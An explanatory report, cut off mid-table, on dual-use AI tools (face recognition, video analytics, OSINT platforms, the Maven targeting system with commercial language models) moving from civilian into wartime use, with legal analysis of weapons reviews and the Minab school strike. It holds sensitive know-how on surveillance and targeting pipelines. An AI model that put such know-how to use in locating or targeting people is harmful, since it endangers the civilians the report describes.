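# Assessing dual-use AI tools that move between civilian and wartime uses

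## Background: the tools, the two bodies of law and the kinds of assessment

A dual-use AI tool is an AI system that can serve both civilian and military or security purposes, with or without modification. A pharmacy chain may buy one to spot shoplifters, a newsroom to find where a video was filmed, and a police force to identify a suspect. An army may use the same product in war. Most testing and legal scrutiny of such a product concerns its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has declared. Using it for something else is repurposing. The dispute is about who should judge and limit repurposing for use in armed conflict, where the same output can lead to detention or an attack.

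An assessor learns little about a tool from the label "dual-use" alone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which governs exports from the EU, defines dual-use items as items, including software, that can be used for both civil and military purposes. An item can meet this definition whatever its maker intended, so the definition covers a great deal of ordinary software. CESAER's *A dual-use research & innovation framework for Europe* (2026), a statement by an association of universities of science and technology, accepts a yes-or-no test for export law but argues that for research programmes it is more useful to ask how much defence relevance a technology has.

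Some suppliers sell to both civilian and military markets from the start. ROC (2025), an American face recognition company, advertises biometrics "built for defense, public safety, and digital trust", and Biometric Update, a trade outlet, reported earlier that ROC's users included national defence bodies, police and banks. Use in war may already be part of such a product's intended purpose, in which case a rule triggered only by repurposing would not apply.

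### How the tools work

An open-source intelligence (OSINT) platform gathers and sorts information that is already public. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (OHCHR, 2020), the UN human rights office's guide for people who investigate atrocities online, defines open-source information as anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes social media posts, videos, satellite imagery, government data and paid databases. The guide uses "intelligence" only for open-source information collected to inform decisions, most often military or political ones. The platform collects the material, searches and translates it, and links accounts, places and dates. It then produces a ranked list of items, a map, or a chart of who is in touch with whom. In peacetime, a journalist, a company's security analyst,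 a police officer or a war crimes investigator reads the result and decides what to do next.

OHCHR warns of a "mosaic effect", in which data sets that seem harmless on their own, even anonymised ones, can identify a person when combined. For example, a gym selfie, a work rota and a photograph taken from a balcony might together be enough to show where a particular person sleeps.

A video analytics platform takes in live or recorded footage from fixed cameras, vehicles or drones. It typically detects objects in each frame, such as a person or a van, links the detections across frames into a track, and compares the track with a rule set by the operator, such as raising an alarm if anyone crosses a certain fence after dark. The output is a box on a screen, a count, a path across several cameras, or an alert. Shop managers use these tools to see how customers move about, traffic controllers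 use them to find broken-down lorries, and guards use them to decide which screens to watch. The track does not identify anyone by name unless the operator adds a number-plate reader or a face recognition service. Armies combine the same kinds of feed. Delta, the Ukrainian military's system for following the battlefield, combines footage from drones, satellites and stationary cameras with reports from scouts and informants, according to *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

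A face recognition service uses a neural network to compare faces. Its developer trains the network on a very large number of photographs, adjusting it until it turns pictures of the same person into similar strings of numbers, called templates, and pictures of different people into dissimilar ones. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the service compares two templates, for example to check that a traveller is the holder of a passport. In identification, or one-to-many search, it compares the template of one "probe" photograph with every template in a "gallery", such as a police force's mugshots. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the service returns either the best candidates or only those that score at or above a threshold.

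Two error rates describe a search, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, defines both:

- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return somebody at or above the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them at or above the threshold.

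Raising the threshold lowers the rate of false identifications but raises the rate of misses. Both rates can be very low on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best system in a test on a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots made about one false identification in 300 searches and one miss in 2,000.

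A larger gallery also makes false matches more likely, because each added face is another chance of one. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent (a simplification), a search of *N* faces produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in a million, this probability is about 1% for a gallery of 10,000 and about 63% for a gallery of a million. An operator who moves to a much larger gallery therefore has to raise the threshold, and accept more misses, to keep false matches rare.

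NIST states explicitly that the score is not a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person, and each developer picks its own scale. Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold, and that choice matters a great deal. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's Rekognition service at its default setting of 80%, the software matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement.

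In peacetime, people act on a match in different ways. A detective can do without the threshold and look through a ranked list of lookalikes. At a boarding gate, the threshold has to be high because staff seldom step in. Patrick Grother of NIST has contrasted the errors by their consequences: a phone that fails to recognise its owner is a nuisance that a second try usually fixes, while a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

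### One match, from the shop to the checkpoint

Suppose a service matches a man's face to a name on a list, and the match is wrong.

In a shop, the list holds people whom staff suspect of theft. A guard gets an alert and has perhaps a minute before the customer leaves. The likely harm from a false match is a humiliating confrontation, a search or a ban. Customers suffered such harms at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission found that the system produced thousands of false matches, and in one case staff searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

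In police work, the gallery may be mugshots or driving licence photographs, and the probe may be a still from a security camera. The detective has days or weeks to look for an alibi or a second witness, and ought to treat the match as a lead. Police do not always take that time. Officers arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a facial recognition search on a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. He spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, and it took him two years to clear his name. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026.

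A soldier at a military checkpoint might use the same software on a tablet. The list then holds suspected enemy fighters or collaborators, and an OSINT platform may have helped to compile it. The gallery may be far larger than any police force's. Clearview AI, whose service Ukraine has used in the war, claims to have more than 70 billion face images scraped from the internet. The soldier has a minute or two to decide, in bad light, with a queue forming and good reason to fear a bomb. The man may have no lawyer, no working phone and no common language with the person holding him. If the soldier trusts the match, the man is detained. If his name and location reach people who select targets, he may be attacked later.

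A match at the checkpoint is weaker evidence that the software has found the right person, even though the code is unchanged and the supplier's test results remain true of the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people pass the checkpoint in a day, five of them are on the list, and the false positive rate stays at the mugshot figure of 0.3%. The software would wrongly flag about 30 people and correctly flag at most five, so about six in seven of those flagged would be the wrong person. A detective who searches only for people already under suspicion on other grounds starts from much better odds of a correct match, using the same software at the same threshold.

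Misses also do more harm at the checkpoint, since an attacker who gets through may kill people. A commander therefore has a legitimate reason to lower the threshold, which produces more false matches. Face recognition has had benefits in wartime too. The German Marshall Fund's *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine* (2024) credits it with helping to identify missing people and Russian soldiers, but warns of misidentification and mass surveillance.

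A human reviewer is only a partial safeguard in any of these places, because software makes most of its mistakes on hard images, which people judge badly too. The reviewer at the checkpoint also has the least time and the least other evidence.

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a non-binding method for assessing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, treats repurposing as a risk factor because a new context, new data or a new way of turning outputs into decisions can materially change a system's risks. It advises assessors to update or repeat their work when this happens. Its example is a face recognition system for checking identity that an operator starts using to pick out petty criminals at a concert. Moving that system from a concert to a wartime checkpoint would be a much larger change.

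### Human rights law and the law of war

International human rights law governs how states treat individuals. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *International Humanitarian Law and International Human Rights Law*, it applies in principle at all times, including in war, and protects everyone, but whether it also binds armed groups is unsettled. A state needs a legal basis and a justification before it watches someone, because Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Privacy questions remain even when the information is public, as OHCHR points out. To detain someone, the state needs lawful grounds, which the detainee must be able to challenge in court. The strictest rule covers killing. The state may not arbitrarily deprive anyone of life, and in ordinary policing it may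 use lethal force only as a last resort against a grave and imminent threat.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, applies only in armed conflict and binds all parties, including rebel groups. It has few rules on surveillance itself; reconnaissance is an ordinary part of war. Its rules on detention are looser than those of peacetime. In a war between states, a party may hold captured enemy soldiers as prisoners of war without charging them, and may intern civilians if security makes it necessary. Parties must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must not attack a military objective if the harm to civilians would be disproportionate. An enemy soldier can be a lawful target even when not threatening anyone. A civilian loses protection from attack only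 while taking a direct part in hostilities.

Matching a face to a name therefore has different legal consequences in war. A detective can treat a match as a reason to investigate someone further, but that person keeps the same rights whoever he turns out to be. A soldier may rely on it to decide whether a man is a civilian or a fighter, and so whether the law permits an attack on him. Both human rights law and the law of war apply at the checkpoint, but a state can partly suspend only the former.

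### Suspensions, exclusions and assessments

Derogation is a state's temporary suspension of some treaty rights during a war or other grave emergency. The state must give notice and meet certain conditions, and it may never suspend certain core rights. Humanitarian law permits no derogation because it was written for such emergencies. An exemption is a clause that places an activity, such as national security, entirely outside a law or treaty, so a state relying on one may not need an emergency or have to give notice.

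Under export control, a company needs a government licence to send certain items abroad. EU law counts transmitting software electronically as an export. According to a summary of the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal information site, applicants must give the authorities full information on the destination, the end user (who will use the item) and the end use (what it will be used for).

A human rights impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system could harm, how grave and how likely the harm would be, and what to do about it. Under the Council of Europe method, gravity depends on how serious the harm is, how many people and which people it affects, and whether it can be undone. A safety assessment uses testing and risk analysis to determine whether a system performs reliably and resists failure and misuse. A system can do well in one assessment and badly in the other. For example,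 a face recognition service that never made a mistake would do very well on reliability, but its accuracy would make it more dangerous to journalists if a government added their photographs to its reference images.

There are four main views on who should judge and limit a tool's move into war. Some would leave decisions about wartime use to the state, which is already responsible for its conduct under the law of war. Others would require someone to redo the tool's human rights assessment when the setting becomes a conflict. Supporters of export control want governments to decide at the point of sale who may buy the tool and for what use. A fourth group would let the supplier set the limits through its contracts and any technical control it keeps over the product.

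## What happened when existing tools were taken into war

People on every side of this dispute appeal to what happens in practice, and much of their evidence comes from four quite different cases since 2022. Clearview AI gave Ukraine a service that it had been selling to police. Russian intelligence broke into security cameras in Kyiv. The Ukrainian group Boryviter built its social media tool for the military from the outset, but feeds it posts that people wrote for other reasons. The American targeting system Maven is also a military product, but it contains a commercial language model.

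### Clearview AI in Ukraine

Clearview sells one-to-many face searches, and each result links to the web page where the company found the picture. In *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company* (TIME, November 2023), Bergengruen reports that Clearview's customers had grown to more than 600 law enforcement agencies, including the FBI.

European data protection authorities have repeatedly fined Clearview for scraping these pictures without asking the people in them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. A British tribunal struck down a £7.5 million fine in 2023 because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security bodies, but a higher tribunal overturned that ruling in 2025. These penalties concern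 how Clearview collects and stores images of faces, so they are not evidence of how often it misidentifies people. However, Ukraine is relying on a database that several European regulators consider unlawful.

Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials within days of the February 2022 invasion and offered them the service for free. By late March he was training 85 members of the National Police by video link, and during the session one of them showed that he had already identified two dead Russian soldiers. *Seeing Through the Fog of War* cites an early count from the New York Times of 200 accounts at five agencies and just over 5,000 searches. By November 2023 use had grown to more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies, and the company reported at least 350,000 searches.

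As more people used Clearview's service, they used it for more purposes. In March 2022, vetting people at checkpoints was only a possible use that a company adviser had mentioned to Reuters, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI makes face biometrics service available to Ukraine Ministry of Defense*. Officials later told Bergengruen that they had used it to detect infiltrators at checkpoints, process citizens who had lost their papers and find collaborators. Prosecutors for Crimea used it to identify more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, which allowed the authorities to arrest them when they entered Ukrainian territory. The same office says it traced 198 abducted children through family photographs on Russian social media. The State Bureau of Investigation also used the service to identify business owners who had kept working with Russian companies, and drug dealers unconnected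 to the war.

These uses expose different people to different harms. The interior ministry published the names of dead Russian soldiers on a searchable website, partly to counter Russian denials of heavy losses. The Washington Post reported in April 2022 that Ukrainian volunteers had sent relatives photographs of the corpses. A wrong match could cruelly lead a family to believe that a living man is dead, though he may be able to correct the error by phoning home. A wrong match is more dangerous for a displaced woman without papers, or for a man whom the software links to a militia.

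Bergengruen reports no wrong match in Ukraine. A deputy interior minister, Leonid Tymchenko, recalled that every photograph of a soldier he tried seemed to produce an exact match, even when the man was dead and his face partly burned. This is fairly weak evidence that errors are rare. Ukrainian officials have been reluctant to explain how they use the service or how long they keep the data, and someone held at a checkpoint may never learn that a face search was the reason. The wrongful arrests in the United States probably became known because the defendants had lawyers and case files.

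The headline numbers are also weak evidence of accuracy. Ukraine counts more than 230,000 identified Russian soldiers and officials, against 350,000 searches of all kinds, which would mean that about two searches in three produced a name. That is a remarkably high rate for battlefield photographs, and neither figure comes with a count of the names confirmed by other means. There is also some reason to doubt identifications of the dead in particular, because a US Department of Energy report cited by ZME Science found the technology much less effective on decomposing bodies.

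The most serious criticism of the service's use in Ukraine is still a prediction. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an American anti-surveillance group, warned that a mismatch at a checkpoint or in battle could lead to civilian deaths, as Security Affairs reported from a Reuters interview. Ton-That answered that users should always combine the service with other means of identification. How often soldiers at checkpoints do so is unknown, and Ton-That told The Record that what his company can control is who gets access.

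### Cameras that an enemy broke into

On 2 January 2024, the day of a large missile attack on Kyiv, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had disabled two cameras that Russian intelligence had hacked. One was on the balcony of a block of flats, where the residents' association used it to monitor the grounds. According to the SBU, the hackers changed its angle and streamed the footage on YouTube, which let them observe nearby air defences and critical infrastructure. The other belonged to a second residential complex, where residents used it to monitor their car park. The SBU said that Russia used such footage to prepare and adjust strikes on the capital, but it did not link a particular hit to either camera.

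The agency also said it had blocked about 10,000 cameras since the start of the invasion, and it asked owners to stop streaming from theirs. In May 2025, American, British and other allied agencies warned that Russian military intelligence had targeted more than 10,000 cameras, most of them in Ukraine, near places such as border crossings and railway stations, to follow aid shipments. Their figure covers attempts to gain access to cameras, many of which may have failed.

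Iran appears to have used the method against Israel in the June 2025 war. Refael Franco, a former deputy head of Israel's cyber directorate, said on the radio that Iranians were trying to connect to private cameras to see where their missiles had landed and improve their aim. Amazon's security researchers later reported that a hacking group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry had accessed live camera feeds from Jerusalem six days before a missile attack on the city. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that anyone used the pictures to choose a target.

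In the best-known account from the 2026 war, the Financial Times reported in March, citing unnamed sources, that Israeli intelligence had been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and had used them to learn the habits of the bodyguards around Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An air strike killed Khamenei on the first day of the war. The sources also described software that recorded each guard's address, duty hours and route to work in an individual file. Neither government has confirmed the details.

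Only the Tehran account involves much AI. In Kyiv, one person watching a stream could see where a missile fell. Software matters when there are more feeds than people can watch, because it can pick out the same car on forty cameras over several months.

Unlike with face recognition, the danger to civilians here doesn't depend on a mistake. A camera that works perfectly and gives the attacker an accurate picture can still get the neighbours killed if a missile aimed at the power station behind them falls short. Rescuers are also at risk if the attacker uses the picture to decide whether to fire again. A test of how accurately the software detects people and vehicles would have missed the weakness, which was in the passwords and remote access that a residents' association managed. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes a proposal by Ukraine's interior ministry for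 a nationwide network of cameras with face recognition. Such a network would let an intruder see much more.

### Social media posts as military intelligence

Journalists and war crimes investigators work out where a video was filmed by comparing it with maps and satellite images. Armies use the same method to find enemy soldiers, and some are now automating its earlier steps.

Boryviter's ODCR Assistant is an example of this automation, though more modest than the press coverage implies. In mid-2025 it was in testing and took in about 1,000 posts a day from military blogs, general public channels and the accounts of Russian soldiers and weapons specialists, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine Develops AI to Track Russian Troops Through Social Media*. The software sorts posts by "green" and "red" keywords, which indicate whether a post is likely to be useful. Posts with only green keywords go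 on to a second stage, where a neural network looks for the observations, discussion, conclusions and recommendations that give the tool its name. Human analysts then read the results.

The tool in Khomenko's article collects lessons from the enemy's experience, such as what Russian technicians write about a weapon that keeps failing. Despite the headline, the article doesn't describe finding anyone, so it would be wrong to cite it as a proven case of AI locating soldiers. Still, to locate soldiers, a pipeline that collects posts, filters them and passes the best to an analyst would need different keywords and a way to extract places.

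Posts have revealed soldiers' positions. In August 2022 a pro-war Russian journalist published photographs from a Wagner mercenary base in Popasna, in occupied eastern Ukraine. One showed a sign with the street address, and Ukrainian forces hit the building about a week later.

Civilians can reveal military positions too. In March 2022 a Russian strike on the Retroville shopping centre in Kyiv killed at least eight people. The SBU then detained a man who had posted a TikTok video of Ukrainian military vehicles parked beside it, and said his post had helped the attackers. It is doubtful how much the post helped, because Russia's defence ministry released drone footage of a rocket launcher near the building, so Russian forces had another way to find the launcher. In public accounts of Popasna and Retroville, people spotted the posts, and there is no mention of AI. A tool that reads thousands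 of posts a day would make such finds more common.

People who post about military movements face risks from both sides. Ukraine made it a crime in March 2022 to publish the movements or positions of its troops, and an occupying army may treat anyone who films its vehicles as a spy. A civilian who deliberately sends an army the location of enemy soldiers may count as taking a direct part in hostilities. Someone who films a convoy because it is blocking the road is not taking part, but the two reports may look identical once software has reduced them to a place, a time and a vehicle type. People in the background of a picture are even worse off, because they did not choose to publish anything and will not know that an analyst is looking at their street.

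Mistakes are also easy to make. People repost old videos as new ones, and a unit may have left a school or a hospital by the time an analyst finds a picture of it there. An analyst who takes the time to check a recent satellite image can catch this.

### Maven and the Minab school

Palantir, an American data analysis company, supplies the US military with software called the Maven Smart System. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer explained that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and proposed how to do it, including which munitions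 to use. Maven was already intended for targeting, so nobody repurposed the system as a whole.

The clearest dual-use part of Maven was its language model, Anthropic's Claude, which companies also use for office work and programming. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Palantir's underlying software is a more mixed case. The company sells Gotham to armies and intelligence agencies and a similar product, Foundry, to banks, corporations and civilian ministries. According to The Insider's *General AI*, it markets the layer that connects language models to a customer's data for military, government and business work. The software is therefore dual-use when it joins up scattered records, but not when it matches a missile to a building.

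Grok, a general-purpose model from Elon Musk's company, was used in this war as well as Claude. While defending one of Musk's data centres in a lawsuit, the US government said it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran, according to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026).

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help. One of the buildings hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children; other counts range from 156 to at least 175.

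The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. American records had classified the building as a naval facility, though it had looked like a school for about a decade. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International (2026) published a satellite image from December 2025, three months before the strike, showing a wall around the school and people in front of it. An American intelligence analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019. Nobody involved in the targeting saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, and the systems that held the information did not communicate with each other.

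The fullest press account of Maven's part comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays the sequence of events. In that account, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among its recommended targets. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The specialists responsible for identifying civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

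Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, however, called the initial rush to blame AI mistaken. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), a review by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also concluded that investigations pointed to human failure. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

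These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people left a false record in a database, the software processed it as designed, and officers trusted the result. In that case, Palantir can truthfully deny a malfunction, and "over-reliance on AI" can still fairly describe what the officers did. This kind of error also predates AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases.

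AI may have added speed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing military tasks can make such errors faster. It is untested whether officers with hours to spare would have opened a recent image of the site. Better image recognition would probably not have saved the school. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, but no published account suggests that the software misread a picture of Minab.

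The UN mission reported in September 2026 and judged the strike more harshly than the leaks had. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission said American forces relied on intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, did not verify it adequately, and acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile. The intelligence about the commander and the stale label could both have contributed to the strike, since it is easier to believe a commander is in a building marked as military. The mission's findings are not legally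 binding, and the White House and the State Department reject them.

The Pentagon's inquiry might settle much of this, but it remains unpublished. An anonymous official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said that a preliminary assessment had already found the United States at fault by March, when the military opened a formal investigation. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, covered a public demand for the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections to release them. O'Connor found that the results were still unreleased on 26 November.

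Outsiders have filled some of the gap with the same open-source methods that help armies find targets. The Associated Press reconstructed the attack from video, public records and interviews, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The research group Airwars spent months searching open sources and published the names and ages of the dead (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

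The table compares the civilian and wartime uses in each case. For Maven, the civilian use is that of the commercial software and models it drew on.

| Case | User | Data | Purpose | Severity of an error | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI in Ukraine | From police to 18 Ukrainian agencies, including border guards | The same scraped faces; new search photographs of the dead, prisoners and travellers | From finding suspects to naming the dead, vetting people at checkpoints and finding collaborators | From wrongful arrest to wartime detention, and possibly death | Fair for a misnamed body; poor at a checkpoint, where the person may not know about the search |
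| Hacked cameras | From residents and traffic authorities to enemy intelligence | The same live footage, sometimes from a new angle | From guarding property to preparing and assessing strikes | From a missed theft to deaths, which accurate footage can also cause | Good if someone finds the intrusion and cuts the feed; none after a strike |
| Social media analysis | From journalists and investigators to military analysts | The same public posts, including bystanders | From reporting and evidence to military lessons and, in some cases, locating troops | From a false news story to an attack on the wrong place | Fair if an analyst checks recent images; the people shown cannot object |
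| Maven in Iran | From businesses and ministries to US military planners | From company records to military target records, imagery and signals | From office work and planning to recommending targets | From a bad business decision to more than 150 deaths at Minab | Years before the strike, when public images showed a school; minutes once the site was on a list |

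## The case for leaving wartime use to the state and the law of war

A defence official could accept everything in those four cases and still see no role for a civilian assessor. The UN mission faulted American forces at Minab for failing to verify the target adequately, and the law of war already obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets. On this view, armies need to follow the rules they already have, and a second set written with shops and police forces in mind would add work without protecting anyone.

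### Why states claim the decision

Part of the argument is about who has authority. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Union to respect essential state functions and leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The Statute of the Council of Europe places national defence outside its remit. Supporters think this makes sense because governments, unlike regulators in Brussels or Strasbourg, answer to their voters if they lose a war.

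The EU's AI Act exempts both national security and military uses, and according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the two exemptions had different origins. France, with support from Italy and Sweden, pushed to keep surveillance and intelligence a sovereign matter. For armed conflict, the legislators deferred to international humanitarian law and national rules, reasoning that public international law should govern the use of lethal force. This deference is easier to test against evidence than a claim of sovereignty, because it assumes that adequate rules exist elsewhere. In the think tank's opinion, those rules have not kept pace.

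The practical reasons for leaving wartime use to the state are secrecy and speed. An infiltrator could use a published assessment of face recognition at checkpoints to learn where the cameras are, whose photographs are in the gallery and how poor the light must be for the software to fail. Assessment also takes time. Ukrainian police were training on Clearview about a month after the invasion, and a proper consultation with the people likely to be searched would probably have taken longer than the battle for Kyiv.

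These are good reasons against a public assessment in the middle of an emergency, but much weaker reasons against a confidential assessment, or one that an army carries out in peacetime when it buys the software. The American military, for example, had used Maven for years before the war with Iran.

The substantive argument seems stronger. A commander planning an attack has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and an outside assessor usually knows little about the advantage. The law of war also gives armies reasons to use these tools. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that humanitarian law permits armies to collect information and even requires it, since they cannot distinguish civilians from fighters without it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*,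 from April 2025, recommends that forces fighting in cities consult open-source repositories to learn where civilians are, and accepts that AI could help collect and summarise them. If a civilian rule kept an OSINT platform out of a headquarters, the officers there might plan the same strike with older information.

Some defence specialists also worry about civilian AI rules that do not apply to armies at all. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, an Atlantic Council paper, calls the exemptions "porous" because the technology is dual-use, and describes three ways in which costs could leak through:

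- Civilian rules shape the market. If governments restrict AI in policing, developers have fewer customers for covert surveillance or pattern detection, and the military versions may cost more or never appear.
- Courts may interpret civilian law in ways that limit what security agencies can do at home, or that make them liable outside operations.
- Compliance costs money, which somebody in the supply chain has to pay. A public register of commercial models could also help a hostile intelligence service work out what an army's tools are built on.

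Cheverton spent fifteen years at the British Ministry of Defence, and PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper. The paper describes almost all of these costs as things that "could" happen and does not estimate the size of any of them. Its recommendations also fit awkwardly with leaving defence alone, because Cheverton wants defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones where they can and to adopt civilian tools for risk assessment and assurance, to save time and money.

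### The weapons review, step by step

States mainly offer the weapons review in place of a civilian assessment. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties, including Ukraine and Russia, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. The United States and Israel still conduct reviews, though the United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it without a treaty.

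Suppose an army wants to buy a video analytics platform that a supermarket chain uses, in order to follow vehicles near the front.

The state's duty to review the platform would begin early. Buchan gives the example of surveillance software being developed for the police, which the state must review once it decides that the software would be useful in armed conflict. A state that buys a finished product must do its own review, whatever the vendor or another government has concluded. Britain does this even for equipment that another country's forces already use. The reviewer could therefore consider the supermarket's test results as evidence, but they could not replace the state's own review.

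The protocol does not say who should carry out the review. Some states have standing committees, while others could leave it to one official, or even to a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could properly review complex AI, because the reviewer must understand the training data and test results, and may need the developer's engineers to explain them. That would make the reviewer rather dependent on the company trying to sell the system.

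The reviewer then looks for a specific prohibition, such as the ban on chemical weapons. If there is none, as with video analytics, the reviewer next asks, according to an ICRC factsheet, whether the expected use would comply with the general rules that apply to all weapons, means and methods. For the army's platform, the main question is whether soldiers who rely on it could still tell a military lorry from a baker's van.

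In Buchan's reading, the reviewer must consider all international law that binds the state, including human rights law. If the platform's normal use involves mass surveillance, the reviewer may have to consider civilians' right to privacy and tell commanders to limit the scope, duration and intensity of the surveillance. A thorough weapons review would therefore overlap a good deal with the human rights assessment that defence ministries say they do not need.

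However, the reviewer examines only normal or expected use, not possible misuse. If the army buys the platform to follow vehicles and an officer later uses it to follow a journalist, the review may not have covered that use.

A reviewer can also approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes civilians from combatants well only at low speed in good weather. Commanders would get a checklist limiting its use to those conditions. The same approach could limit the army's platform to vehicles in daylight. A harder example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks suspected fighters to their homes. Because its purpose puts families at risk, Buchan thinks reviewers must warn commanders of this, require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack, and tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition.

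#### When the function changes

According to Buchan, an existing system needs a new review when it changes materially. Software that defends an army's own network would need one if engineers modified it to attack the enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan rejects the idea that review should continue throughout a system's life, an approach Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons.

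But repurposing often involves no modification. An army might buy video analytics to guard its depots, where nobody would call it a means of warfare, and two years later use the same code to choose targets. It is a little unclear whether a test based on material change to the system would catch this. Britain's published policy is clearer, because any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review. The ICRC likewise calls for an updated review whenever an army uses a decision-support system in a new way, and for the developer to retest the system when its intended use changes. Such a rule works only if the officer who finds the new use tells the reviewer.

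### Does a tool that only informs a decision count?

Most of the software in this dispute does not fire weapons. Whether Article 36 covers an OSINT platform, for example, depends on how broadly a state reads the words "means or method of warfare", which the protocol does not define.

Buchan uses a common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Commentators infer that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. The definition excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. It covers Lavender, which Israel has used to mark suspected Hamas fighters as potential targets in Gaza, even though people make the final decision.

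The ICRC says states must review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system, or part of the process in which they expect to use one. It says they should also consider reviewing every such system involved in decisions to use force, detain or intern, at least as good practice. So the ICRC treats reviewing the system used at the checkpoint, where a match may lead to a man's detention, mostly as good practice. A post on the ICRC's blog goes further and argues for reviewing "technologies of warfare" in general, because an army's choice of unarmed technology may affect what it can do as much as its choice of weapons.

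American practice is much narrower. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods more generally. A 1979 Army regulation limited "weapon system" to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a middle position on components. When an army reviews a missile, it has to consider a targeting sensor that it installs as part of the missile system.

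The table shows how these standards seem to apply to four uses. The answers are inferences from the standards' wording, and government lawyers might disagree.

| Use of the tool | Buchan's targeting test | ICRC position | US review policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming dead soldiers from photographs | No review | No review | No review |
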